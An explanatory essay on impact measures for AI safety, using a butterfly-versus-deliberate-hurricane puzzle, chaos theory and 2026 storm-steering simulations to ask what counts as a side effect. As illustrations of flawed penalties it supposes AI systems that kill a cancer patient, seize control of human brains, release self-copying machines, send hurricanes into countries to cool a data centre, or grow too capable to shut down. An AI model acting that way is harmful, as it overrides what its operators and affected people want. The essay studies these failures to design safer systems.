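# The Butterfly and the Deliberate Hurricane: What Makes a Consequence a Side Effect?

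## The butterfly, the hurricane and what they are meant to show

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), a side effect is a change that a system makes to the world that its task did not require. If a robot breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, the broken vase is a side effect, because the robot could have gone around it. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for a definition precise enough for a machine to act on, and many hoped to find one without first writing down everything that people value. Two examples about the weather show why such a definition is hard to find.

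The butterfly and the hurricane come from a May 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, was interviewing Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind who works on ways to make AI systems avoid side effects. Filan asked her to suppose that a butterfly flaps its wings and that this changes all of the weather on Earth a year later. "Probably that shouldn't count as a side effect", he said, even though it makes everything rather different. Then he supposed that he deliberately intervened in the climate to make sure that a hurricane hit a city of great importance to human civilisation. He hoped that would count. He asked how the two differ, "except for you care about one but not the other so much", and whether anyone could measure side effects in a way that is "independent of what humans want". Krakovna thought this probably wasn't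 possible if the measure was also to be useful.

The comparison has a short history. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, had four months earlier contrasted a hurricane with the changes in the weather that any agent causes by moving around, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's page *Low impact* had set a butterfly beside a hurricane made on purpose before that. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions: a person, a robot, a program.)

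### Why researchers wanted a definition

The standard example of a side effect is the vase in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and gives it a score for doing so. A vase of water stands in the way. If the score depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going round it takes longer. The designer can subtract points for a broken vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and anyone who tries to list every such hazard in advance will leave some out. Amodei and colleagues suggested that the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

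The list gets longer as the system gets more capable. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) consider a system told to cure a particular person's cancer. A weak system will look for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful one could satisfy the same instruction by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The designer adds a clause against killing, then one against imprisoning people, then others to protect happiness and liberty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced small simulated worlds for testing such problems, calls the use of explicit constraints "both labor-intensive and brittle".

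The instruction "Do this, and disturb little else" looked much shorter. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, calls its subject the "do nothing else" part of the problem. Yudkowsky's page describes the hope that having few side effects might be an idea with a simple core, which a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas a list of bad effects has no such core because what is bad or important depends on human values in all their detail. Krakovna called the approach "minimalistic value alignment" in her conversation with Filan. A system built this way might not do exactly what people want, but it could at least avoid catastrophe.

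There was also reason to think that change would be a rough stand-in for harm. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a disturbance made without regard to their wishes will usually make things worse. For this reason, Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be negative on average, though they granted that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. Filan was asking about value-neutral measures, which measure change without using any information about what people want.

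The term "side effects", which researchers applied to cleaning robots in 2016, is still in use. In the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) lists controlling side effects among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes models that fill in the details of a vague instruction "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) extends the idea to reading, because looking something up can prevent an agent from making a change it needs to make later. Written guidance like OpenAI's leaves the model to judge what counts as a side effect, whereas the earlier researchers wanted a formula.

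### How an impact measure works

An impact measure is a rule that gives a number for how much an agent's action changes the world. The designer multiplies that number by a weight and subtracts it from the agent's score for the task, and the amount subtracted is the impact penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total, in slightly simplified notation, as

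r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the score for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline, the state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d quantifies how far apart the two states are, and β is the weight.

A made-up example shows how the weight β affects the robot's choice. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room and loses 1 for every second of travel. The straight route takes 4 seconds and the detour 5, so without a deviation penalty the straight route wins by 6 points to 5. Suppose also that the deviation is 4 if the vase breaks and 1 if the robot crosses with the vase intact. With β = 1, the straight route earns 2, the detour 4 and standing still 0, so the robot takes the detour. With β = 0.1, the straight route earns 5.6 and the detour 4.9, so the robot goes straight and breaks the vase. With β = 10, both routes score well below zero,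 so the robot stays where it is.

The formula penalizes necessary and unnecessary changes alike. Krakovna and colleagues compare breaking the vase with breaking eggs, which is necessary to make an omelette. If the penalty is weighted sensibly, the omelette is worth the penalty for breaking eggs, but the second or so that the robot saves by walking through the vase is not worth the penalty for breaking it.

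The designer has to choose both the baseline s′ and the deviation measure d, and both choices matter. If the baseline is the state of the room when the robot started, the robot has a reason to prevent every later change, including those that nature or other people would have caused anyway. Most proposals therefore compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Amodei and colleagues noticed that even "nothing" can be hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while it holds a heavy box is hardly being passive. They also pointed out that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on how the designer describes the state of the room and measures distances between states.

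The weather poses the same problem on a much larger scale. The butterfly matters to anyone building a machine because robots move air too. If the deviation measure gives a high number to the weather that follows from a wingbeat, it will also give a high number to every route across the room, and the robot will stand still. The designer can lower β until the robot moves, but by then the penalty for breaking a vase may be almost zero. Lindner and colleagues describe this dilemma for any surroundings in which small disturbances grow. Leaving the weather out of the calculation is no better, since an agent could then send a storm wherever one would help with its task, without penalty. A measure therefore has to satisfy both of Filan's verdicts.

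The measure can serve two purposes, which Armstrong (2017) separated in *Low impact versus low side effects* after a conversation with Krakovna. The mathematics is much the same for both. The designer lists a huge number of variables (stock prices, air pressure, the odds of a film winning an Oscar), gives each a weight and adds up the deviations from a baseline. Suppose an AI system is looking for a cure for cancer and the surface of Venus meanwhile warms by one degree. A designer who wants to limit side effects should give that variable a low weight, because people would happily accept slightly different weather on Venus in exchange for the cure. For a designer who wants low impact, the warming is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could affect something so distant and so massive, and the low-impact penalty was meant to stop the system from using that sort of power.

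Armstrong's baselines for low impact and low side effects also differ. A low-impact system can always reach its baseline by doing nothing. For low side effects, the designer has to describe something like a world without cancer and without terrible consequences, and the system may be unable to bring that world about. It will then trade some shortfalls against others, perhaps in ways that nobody would accept. Armstrong's example is a system that takes control of every human brain and uses that control to keep all the other variables close to where they should be.

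A hurricane sent into a city is alarming under either project, because it does terrible harm and only a very powerful agent could arrange it, while a butterfly's wingbeat is alarming under neither. The Venus case is more instructive because it involves that power without the harm. It suggests that an engineer could have a reason to treat the hurricane differently from the wingbeat even if no one cared about the city.

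### Two meanings of "side effect"

Filan's second verdict is odd. He sends the hurricane on purpose, and in ordinary speech, something done on purpose is not a side effect.

Moral philosophers follow ordinary speech here. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates the distinction with a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, and a tactical bomber, who attacks military targets knowing that civilians will die. Both may be equally certain that the same number of people will die, but only the tactical bomber's victims die as a side effect. In this "aim sense", a side effect is an effect the agent did not aim at, whether or not the agent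 foresaw it.

AI researchers usually mean something else by "side effect". Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines it as a disruption of the agent's surroundings that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. In this task sense, a side effect is an effect of the agent's action that its assigned task did not require. If anyone's intention matters, it is the designer's. Lindner and colleagues speak of side effects when a system's behaviour diverges from what its designer intended, and a system can do this deliberately.

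The broken vase is a side effect in both senses, because the robot did not aim at breaking it and the task did not require it, so the example hides the difference between them. The hurricane shows the difference. Suppose an operator tells an AI system to reduce a region's electricity use, and the system does so by steering a hurricane into the largest city. The system aimed at the storm as a means, just as the terror bomber aimed at the deaths, so the storm is not a side effect in the aim sense. It is a side effect in the task sense, because there are gentler ways to save electricity. If the operator had asked for the hurricane instead, the storm would be the task and not a side effect in either sense, even though the damage to the city would be the same.

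Filan does not specify which of these his own version is. He imagines himself intervening in the climate, and nobody has given him a task. The aim sense would reverse his verdicts, since the hurricane would not be a side effect and the butterfly's weather would be, at least if a butterfly aims at anything. I think Filan had the task sense in mind, since he was asking about measures for AI systems, but then the reader has to supply the task.

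A delivery drone can stand in for the butterfly, because it has a task. Its rotors stir the air and so change the weather a year later. The delivery required some change in the weather, because no drone can fly without moving air. It did not require the particular weather that followed, because a slightly different route would have delivered the parcel just as well and led to different weather. So if a side effect is an effect the task did not require, we cannot say whether the drone's effect on the weather is one until we decide how finely to describe it. Choosing this definition does not solve the puzzle, but it makes the question definite: which of an action's unrequired effects should count against the agent?

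### What the pair leaves open

Here is what changes when one moves from the butterfly to the hurricane, and what stays the same.

| Feature | Butterfly | Deliberate hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No aim concerning the weather | The agent wants the storm |
| Foresight | Nobody could say what the wingbeat will lead to | The agent expects the storm and knows where it will strike |
| Harm | Different weather, as likely better as worse | A ruined city |
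| Directness | A year of growing disturbances lies between act and outcome | The agent intervenes to bring about this very outcome |
| Physical change | Large | Large |

The last row matters because, if the two physical changes really are comparable, the amount of change can't be what separates the cases. But the other four rows all differ between the two cases, so we can't tell from this pair which of them matters. A rule based only on aim would match both of Filan's verdicts, and so would a rule based only on foresight, harm or directness, or one that requires several of these at once. Four features, each either present or absent, give sixteen possible kinds of case, and Filan has given a verdict on two of them.

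He is therefore too quick to say "except", because the cases differ in several ways besides how much people care. He can fairly ask whether any of the other differences could be the basis of a measure, but answering that requires further cases.

Lindner and colleagues' earlier version is in one respect the better experiment, because their agent need not want the hurricane. Both the ordinary weather and the storm can result from the same chaotic dynamics, so the two outcomes can differ in harm without differing in aim or directness. Lindner and colleagues still say that "we care less about" the ordinary weather. This is some evidence that harm makes the difference, though a reader who regards a storm that nobody could have predicted as bad luck will not share their judgment.

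Five answers are worth testing. The simplest is that the hurricane changes the world more than the wingbeat does, and the two look equal only under a bad measure of change. A second is that an effect counts against an agent only to the extent that the agent could have foreseen it. A third looks to purpose, meaning what the agent was aiming at and what its task required. A fourth, suggested by Krakovna's own work, is that the hurricane removes options, since ruining a city prevents many things people could otherwise have done. The fifth, already contained in Filan's question, is that people care about the city and hardly at all about the reshuffled weather.

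## What chaotic weather allows: small causes and steered storms

Filan's two cases rely on the assumptions that something as slight as a wingbeat can change all of the weather within a year, and that somebody could send a hurricane to a chosen city. The first is probably true of small disturbances in general, though meteorologists disagree about butterflies. Nobody can yet steer a hurricane to a city, but simulations published in 2026 give some idea of what it would take.

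### Lorenz's rounding error

In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a computer model of the weather with about a dozen variables. Campbell recounts in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (2025) that when Lorenz ran the model again with 0.506 in place of 0.506127, it produced dramatically different weather. Lorenz's explanation, quoted in Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, was that he had copied the number from a printout that showed only rounded values, and that the differences between the two runs then doubled about every four days, until all resemblance disappeared "somewhere in the second month".

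These figures are consistent. The rounding removed about one part in 4,000. A difference that doubles every four days doubles twelve times in 48 days, which multiplies it by 4,096.

Lorenz's model had no randomness, so the same starting numbers always gave the same weather. He had come upon sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the defining property of a chaotic system. Tiny differences in the starting state grow until the later states are unrelated in detail.

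Lorenz (1972) introduced the butterfly eleven years later in *Predictability*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, when he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He was anxious not to seem frivolous, so he began with two propositions. If one flap can help cause a tornado, so can every other flap by that butterfly, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of larger creatures, including people. And if a flap can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one.

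How long would a flap need? Lorenz estimated that small errors in the broad features of the weather double in about three days. Take "full size" to mean the difference between the weather on two unrelated days, and suppose that a wingbeat disturbs the atmosphere by a trillionth of that. The disturbance then has to grow by a factor of 10¹²:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹², and 40 doublings × 3 days = 120 days

The trillionth is a guess, but it hardly matters, because a disturbance a thousand times weaker needs only ten more doublings, or another month. About 121 doublings fit in a year, enough to bring one part in 10³⁶ up to full size, so Filan's "a year later" allows more time than needed.

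The calculation assumes that the disturbance grows and that it doubles at a constant rate. Lorenz did not believe the rate was constant. Growth slows once errors become large, which adds some time, but errors in fine detail, such as the positions of individual clouds, double within hours or less, which could shorten the total by much more. He was also unsure whether the influence of something as small as a butterfly could spread. It might spread only in turbulent air. An error might also travel thousands of miles within one hemisphere without crossing the equator, in which case a wingbeat in Brazil would not affect Texas. He called the evidence for instability "overwhelming" but left the question about the butterfly open.

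### The dispute over the flap

In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) argues that most people have learned the wrong lesson from Lorenz. In the 120-day calculation, a forecaster can always extend the forecast by making the initial error smaller. Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, thinks the real atmosphere is harder to predict than that. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain smaller eddies, and errors at each smaller scale grow faster and spread to larger scales.

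Palmer gives an example. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose such a model can forecast large storms seven days ahead, and suppose that halving the size of the boxes brings in details whose errors grow twice as fast as those at the scale above. Halving the boxes once gains three and a half days, halving them again gains half as much, and so on:

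7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

However fine the boxes become, the forecast never reaches past two weeks. Lorenz had proposed such a limit in 1969, a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". A disturbance at the smallest scales, such as a butterfly's, could therefore reach the large storms in weeks instead of months, if it survives at those scales. When Palmer wrote, nobody knew whether the limit followed strictly from the equations of fluid motion.

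In *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) deny that the condition "if it survives there" can be met. In a reply to Palmer, they hold that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because molecular dissipation dominates at that small scale, meaning that friction within the air turns the motion into heat before it can affect anything larger. They distinguish this claim from sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which they have studied in Lorenz's own models and do not dispute. Pielke later told Campbell that the answer to Lorenz's question was "a categorical NO". In the same article, Shen more mildly called the flap a metaphor that nobody has proven or disproven.

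Shen's position seems the safer one. Friction stops the motion but leaves a trace of warmth, so the air is not exactly as it would have been without the butterfly. Pielke and colleagues would need to show that such a difference can never grow, and their opponents would need to show that it does. Neither side is in a good position to do so, because the best global forecast models in 2024 had boxes about 10 kilometres wide, too coarse to represent a butterfly, and nobody can run the real atmosphere twice.

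Filan's puzzle remains even if a butterfly is too small to affect the weather, because an airport or a large wind farm raises it too. The objection from friction concerns very small scales, and Lorenz thought that thunderstorms that go undetected between weather stations could spoil forecasts of the general weather pattern in the near future. Pielke and colleagues may have narrowed the range of machines that raise the problem. If they are right, a robot carrying a box across a room might not affect next year's weather, but a system that runs an airport would still change all of it.

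### Which storms, and how many

Another claim in Lorenz's talk matters more for side effects than the tornado does. He proposed that, over the years, minuscule disturbances do not change how often tornadoes and other weather events occur. At most, they change the order of these events.

One extra cut of a deck of cards changes every hand for the rest of the evening, but no player can expect more aces because of it. Similarly, a wingbeat may replace every storm of the following year with a different one without changing the average number of storms. Lorenz added that some averages, such as the total rainfall in a week, might be predictable further ahead than the weather pattern itself.

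So "it changes all the weather" can mean changing the statistics of the weather or only changing which places get which weather. A warming climate changes the statistics. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, point out that warmer air can hold more moisture, which makes frequent and intense extremes more likely. The butterfly changes only where and when particular events happen, but this still matters to the people concerned, since one town floods instead of another.

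This distinction does not by itself separate the butterfly from the deliberate hurricane. Steering one storm into a city leaves the climate and the decade's count of hurricanes almost unchanged. The difference appears only in a much narrower statistic, the chance that a hurricane hits that city that week. Steering raises that chance enormously, while a wingbeat, as far as anyone can tell beforehand, does not change it. An impact measure based only on long-run averages would therefore penalize neither.

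### The hurricane that turned

On 13 October 1947, American aircraft dropped 180 pounds of crushed dry ice into a hurricane about 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida, in the first attempt to modify such a storm. The experiment was part of Project Cirrus, a collaboration between General Electric's laboratories and the US military, and followed the discovery at General Electric that dry ice makes very cold liquid water in clouds freeze. According to *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, an account by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, the scientists chose this storm because it had already crossed Florida and was heading out to sea, where it should not affect anyone.

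When the scientists flew out the next day, they found the storm's centre nearly 100 miles west of where they expected. It had made a 135-degree left turn and was growing stronger. On 15 October it struck Savannah, Georgia. One person died, and the damage in Georgia and South Carolina came to $2 million.

Irving Langmuir, the head of GE's laboratory, announced that he was "99% sure" the seeding had changed the storm's course. Threats of lawsuits followed. Francis Reichelderfer, the chief of the Weather Bureau, disagreed and had three of his staff look for an earlier hurricane that had followed a similar track without dry ice. They found one, and the threats eventually faded.

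That precedent makes Langmuir's 99% look foolish, because hurricanes evidently do turn like this unaided, but it cannot show that this hurricane did, which is what the Weather Bureau needed to prove. The website Weather Modification History reports a better argument, that researchers who later studied the air around the storm attributed the turn to a large ridge of high pressure at upper levels. The timing also counts against Langmuir, because the storm was far off course within a day, and disturbances in the broad features of the weather take about three days to double. If Lorenz was right, the dry ice very probably did change the course of hurricanes in later years.

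Such quarrels are hard to end because, as Lorenz said in his talk, anyone who disturbs the atmosphere and then watches it "shall never know what would have happened" otherwise. The US government had the same problem with Project STORMFURY, which ran from 1962 to 1983 and tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. According to NOAA, winds fell by 10 to 30 per cent on four of the eight days when aircraft seeded a storm. This looked promising until observers saw unseeded hurricanes go through similar changes. An impact measure with a do-nothing baseline depends on knowing what would have happened without the action, which these projects could not determine.

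### Moving Sandy

*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) compares simulations of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in October 2012 and struck New Jersey, causing 233 deaths and $65 billion of damage. Huang used Aurora, a model that learned to forecast from past weather data instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. Huang changed the simulated air once, at the start of a seven-day forecast, and compared Sandy's final position with its position in an unaltered run.

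For the Caribbean experiments, Huang looked for places in the winds steering the storm where neighbouring parcels of air would separate fastest. Huang measured this with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent Λ, the rate at which a small separation grows in proportion to e^(Λt). At the three chosen sites, Λ was about 1.5 per day, so the distance between parcels would grow four- to fivefold each day if the winds stayed the same. Huang then imitated cloud seeding there by making some of the water vapour freeze, which dries and warms the air. Huang also tried 25 sites in the Pacific, thousands of kilometres away, and found that those near longitude 165° west affected Sandy most, through large atmospheric waves that travel east along the jet stream.

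| Change to the simulated air | Shift in Sandy's position after seven days |
|---|---|
| Three chosen Caribbean sites, 60% of vapour frozen | 361 km |
| The same sites, 30% frozen | 121 km |
| The same sites, 10% frozen | 9 km |
| Five random sets of Caribbean sites, 60% frozen | 30 to 135 km, average 98 km |
| Three Pacific sites, air warmed by up to 2.5 °C over a wide area | 508 km |
| The same Pacific sites, 60% of vapour frozen | 579 km |

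In both the main Caribbean run and the Pacific run with broad warming, Sandy ended up heading for the open Atlantic instead of New Jersey. After five days, the Caribbean seeding had displaced the storm by only about 36 kilometres. But the storm was by then approaching a region where a small difference in position changed which way it turned, and the displacement grew tenfold in the last two days.

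In Huang's simulations, a steered storm depends on growing disturbances, just as the butterfly's weather does. This weakens the contrast in directness between Filan's cases. The difference in directness now seems to be whether the effect takes days or months, which is a weak basis for calling only one of the outcomes a side effect.

The word "small" needs qualifying, because the main Caribbean experiment warmed the lowest treated layer of air by an average of 21 °C, within three circles that each cover nearly the area of Italy. At 10% freezing, which Huang describes as close to realistic, the storm moved 9 kilometres. Aurora's training data also included Sandy, and the model is not constrained to conserve energy or mass. Huang therefore presents the work as a study of sensitivity, not a plan. Huang, Liu and Lall go further. They report a shift of about 322 kilometres from a gentler version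 of the experiment, with warming of roughly 7 to 10 °C, and call for a research programme that would end in limited trials on real weather. They concede that moving storms would create winners and losers across national borders.

### Turning Fiona into Sandy

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, come closer to what Filan's villain wants, which is to bring a storm in. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic to Canada in September 2022, and asked what change to the weather two days earlier would have sent it to the American coast where Sandy struck. They wanted to give emergency planners and insurers examples of plausible disasters, not to find a way of causing them.

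Their model, NeuralGCM, solves conventional equations for the large-scale flow and adds learned corrections. The model is differentiable, so a computer can work backwards from the outcome to calculate which change to the starting conditions would bring it closer to the target. Hakim and Agrawal repeated this step 1,000 times, rewarding low pressure at the target and penalizing large changes to the starting state. (This is also a score with an impact penalty, but the penalty applies to the cause rather than the result.) The altered Fiona turned sharply west and its pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for the real Sandy. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. The method also worked on four other hurricanes.

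They also made 1,000 random changes to the starting temperatures, matched in average size to the calculated change over part of the Atlantic. None of the resulting storms came near the target. The random changes scattered the storm a little, mostly along its usual path, while the calculated change sent it to the coast. This may be the year's most useful result for Filan's question, because the initial disturbances were roughly the same size and differed only in whether somebody chose them.

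The search used a version of the model with grid points some 300 kilometres apart, too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, although finer versions produced a similar storm from the same starting conditions. Most of the effect came from changes across a wide region of the surrounding atmosphere, which no existing machine could make. Hakim and Agrawal also stress that their method doesn't give a probability for such a storm.

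### What a steerer would have to know

Learned weather models may be poor guides to the butterfly effect. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig divided the ordinary uncertainty in a forecast's starting conditions by 1,000 and tracked how fast the difference grew. It grew rapidly from the small scales upwards in a physics-based model, but the small-scale growth did not appear in Pangu, a learned model. Selz and Craig did not test Aurora or NeuralGCM, and NeuralGCM may behave differently because it solves equations for part of the flow.

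This weakens the steering studies less than it might seem to, because their nudges were broad and strong. It matters more for Huang's weakest experiment, in which seeding patches only 10 kilometres in radius moved Sandy by 0.0 kilometres. A patch of that size covers at most one of Aurora's grid points, and a learned model might damp out a disturbance that the real atmosphere would amplify, so this result is not evidence for Pielke's side of the dispute.

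A more serious difficulty for steering storms is that both studies started from an exactly known state. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, criticised earlier work for relying on "perfect model" experiments, which treat one simulation as the truth even beyond the range of any possible forecast. This criticism applies less to the 2026 runs, which lasted only two to seven days, but anyone steering a real storm would still have to work from incomplete measurements.

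Sawada and colleagues included that handicap in their experiment. They simulated a storm in a physics-based model and gave the program controlling the interventions only imperfect measurements of it. Each hour for three days, the program forecast the storm one hour ahead and chose where to remove moisture from the air near the sea. It weakened the storm under five of six settings, and some of the successful settings confined each intervention to less than 1,000 square kilometres. However, the measurements were far denser than real ones, and the required drying corresponded to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25 to 50 per cent. The task was also easier than that of Filan's villain, because the program had to weaken a storm, not steer it to a chosen place.

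Sawada and colleagues call this a dilemma because the sensitivity that would let a small push control the weather also limits how well anyone can predict what the push will do. With a butterfly, control is close to hopeless. Someone who wanted to release one to wreck a city months later would have to know the rest of the atmosphere more finely than a wingbeat disturbs it, including what every other butterfly was about to do. A flap chosen on purpose is therefore only a thought experiment, but researchers can at least simulate steering a hurricane over a few days with a very large push.

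## Measuring by the size of the change

The simplest answer to Filan is that the hurricane is the bigger change. On this view, an impact measure should add up everything an action changes and penalize large totals, and nobody needs to specify which changes matter.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, explained why such a crude total might be enough. The impact on everything people care about is complicated to measure because it depends on what they care about. The impact on everything is at least as large, since it includes those things. A designer who keeps the total small therefore also keeps the impact on what people care about small, without having to specify what that is.

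A total also covers unforeseen effects better than a list does. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system tasked with painting all cars pink. It might release microscopic machines that copy themselves, paint the cars and then keep copying themselves. A list written before anyone thought of such machines would omit them, but the total would rise with every copy. Yudkowsky suspected that the idea of a big effect might not be unique to humans. He could easily imagine aliens who make decisions quite differently inventing an impact measure that people would also consider safe.

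He set two requirements for such a measure. Even a system with perfect control over every particle in the universe should be unable to exert a large influence and still get a low score. The measure must also not raise so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact, and measures of total change fail this second requirement.

### Counting atoms and adding up distances

Suppose the designer measures impact by counting the particles that an action affects. Yudkowsky points out that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, and that every sneeze has a very slight gravitational effect on atoms in distant galaxies. An action therefore affects every particle that its influence has time to reach. Every action then gets the same maximum impact score, a failure called saturation, and the penalty no longer separates good actions from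 bad.

Adding up distances looks more promising, because the designer now asks how far each atom moved instead of whether it moved at all. In *Low impact*, the penalty for a plan π is proportional to

E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ]

Here o | π₀ is the outcome if the system does nothing, o | π is the outcome if it follows the plan, the double bars stand for the distance between the two, and E is the average over everything the system predicts might happen. Yudkowsky makes the strong assumption, for the sake of argument, that one measure of distance works whether the system describes the world in atoms, quarks or chess moves.

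The Moon now hardly matters, because a pull as weak as the gram's, acting steadily for a year, would shift it by less than the width of a proton. The air still matters far more than a broken vase, as a rough calculation shows. A litre of water contains about 10²⁶ atoms, so knocking a vase that holds a litre one metre to the floor adds about 10²⁶ atom-metres to the total. The atmosphere contains about 2 × 10⁴⁴ atoms. Once the weather has diverged, a typical one is thousands of kilometres from where it would have been, which adds about 10⁵¹ atom-metres. A robot that goes around the vase still stirs the air and adds this amount, and breaking the vase would raise its total by only about one part in 10²⁵.

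A deliberate hurricane doesn't raise the total much either, because the atmosphere is finite. Once two versions of the weather are unrelated, the same parcel of air may be over Peru in one and over Poland in the other, and a further push is as likely to bring the two positions closer as to move them apart. If the storm also moves a trillion kilograms of rubble by ten metres, that adds roughly 3 × 10³⁸ atom-metres, less than a trillionth of what the air has already contributed.

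Yudkowsky asked why it matters whether an agent causes a hurricane on purpose or destroys a target with lightning, if a butterfly's wingbeat can cause a hurricane a year later and the agent is already changing the weather as much as possible. The air molecules would all have moved anyway, so "you might as well have them end up somewhere you want".

The agent's ignorance of the weather doesn't lower the score. Armstrong noticed this in an early post, *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*. An agent may have no idea where a hurricane will strike, but if it expects the storm to strike somewhere different because of what it did, it already knows that the two worlds are far apart. (Counting only the effects that the agent can foresee would change this, and Yudkowsky mentions that repair with some suspicion.)

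A designer could instead measure only the change in the first two weeks. At Lorenz's rate a wingbeat needs about four months to change all of the weather, while Huang's simulated seeding moved Sandy within a week, so the steered storm would score much higher than the butterfly. But an airport disturbs the air far more than a butterfly and would reach the maximum sooner, and if Palmer is right about errors at small scales, two weeks may already be too long. The measure would also miss any harm that arrives after the second week, so an agent would receive no penalty for using a slow poison.

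Saturation also undermines a more modest use of the measure. Yudkowsky suggested that a system might list its plan's effects from largest to smallest, so that its operators could ask about the big ones. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, another contributor argued that a system could learn to treat the size of a change as evidence of its importance. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, the system can at least give each big change that probability of being important. Yudkowsky was wary of relying on people to check the results. He imagined ten checkers who could each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, 440 in all, and who would therefore miss a catastrophe ranked thousandth. If the ranking uses summed distances, nearly every effect ties for first place, so the ranking doesn't help the checkers choose which effects to examine.

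### Three ways to cool a data centre

Suppose an AI system has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, which scores 0 on the task and has an impact of 0. It can cool the building normally, which scores 10 and has an impact of 100. Or it can send hurricanes into industrial countries so that they stop emitting greenhouse gases. This scores 11, because the building becomes slightly easier to cool, and the impact is again 100, because the air was going to move anyway. Each option's total is its task score minus β times its impact.

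| Weight β | Do nothing | Cool normally | Send hurricanes | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | Hurricanes |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Hurricanes |
| 0.105 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Hurricanes |
| 0.2 | 0 | −10 | −9 | Nothing |

Normal cooling never wins. Whatever the weight, the penalty takes the same amount from both ways of cooling, and the hurricanes stay one point ahead:

(11 − 100β) − (10 − 100β) = 1

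Above β = 0.11 the agent does nothing, and below it the agent sends the hurricanes.

In practice, designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the system does what they want. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may jump from a weight at which the system does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. Smaller steps would help if there were a safe weight in between, but in the data-centre case there isn't one. Between 0.10 and 0.11, the hurricanes are the only option worth more than doing nothing, so a designer who lowered the weight very gradually would see the system choose them before any other option.

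A penalty usually involves a trade-off between performance and safety. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes agents that learned to build or remove patterns in small simulated worlds under penalties of various weights. The penalty almost always reduced their performance, and no single weight was clearly best, because each struck a different balance between the two. The designer of the data-centre system cannot strike such a balance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system keeps adjusting as it runs, which yields formal guarantees on how often it violates its limits. With these scores, however, an adjustable weight could prevent the hurricanes only by keeping the agent idle.

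The measure would not need to be much better. If H is the impact of the hurricanes, normal cooling beats doing nothing when β is below 0.1, and it beats the hurricanes when β is above 1/(H − 100). Both can hold only if H is greater than 110. With H = 120, any β between 0.05 and 0.1 would give the right result. But summed distances produce a gap far smaller than the 10 per cent required. The rubble in the earlier calculation would raise H from 100 to only about 100.00000000003.

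Lindner and colleagues call the pull towards idleness an inaction incentive. They find it with the ordinary do-nothing baseline and also with a stepwise baseline, which is reset at each moment to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. They add that this matters most when the surroundings are sensitive to typical actions, those an agent needs for many different tasks, such as moving about. If only firing a weapon had such consequences, a heavy penalty on firing it would hinder the agent little, but moving about also affects the weather.

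The fault may also stay hidden until late. Yudkowsky describes a system that, during training, has a crude picture of cause and effect in which most of its actions leave most of the world unchanged, so the penalty works as the designer hoped. Later the system learns that everything it does affects everything else. The scores then saturate and the penalty stops guiding it, perhaps after it has become too intelligent to shut down. Lindner and colleagues likewise expect the inaction incentive to grow as agents get better at predicting the detailed effects of their actions. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because agents need to predict bad effects to avoid them.

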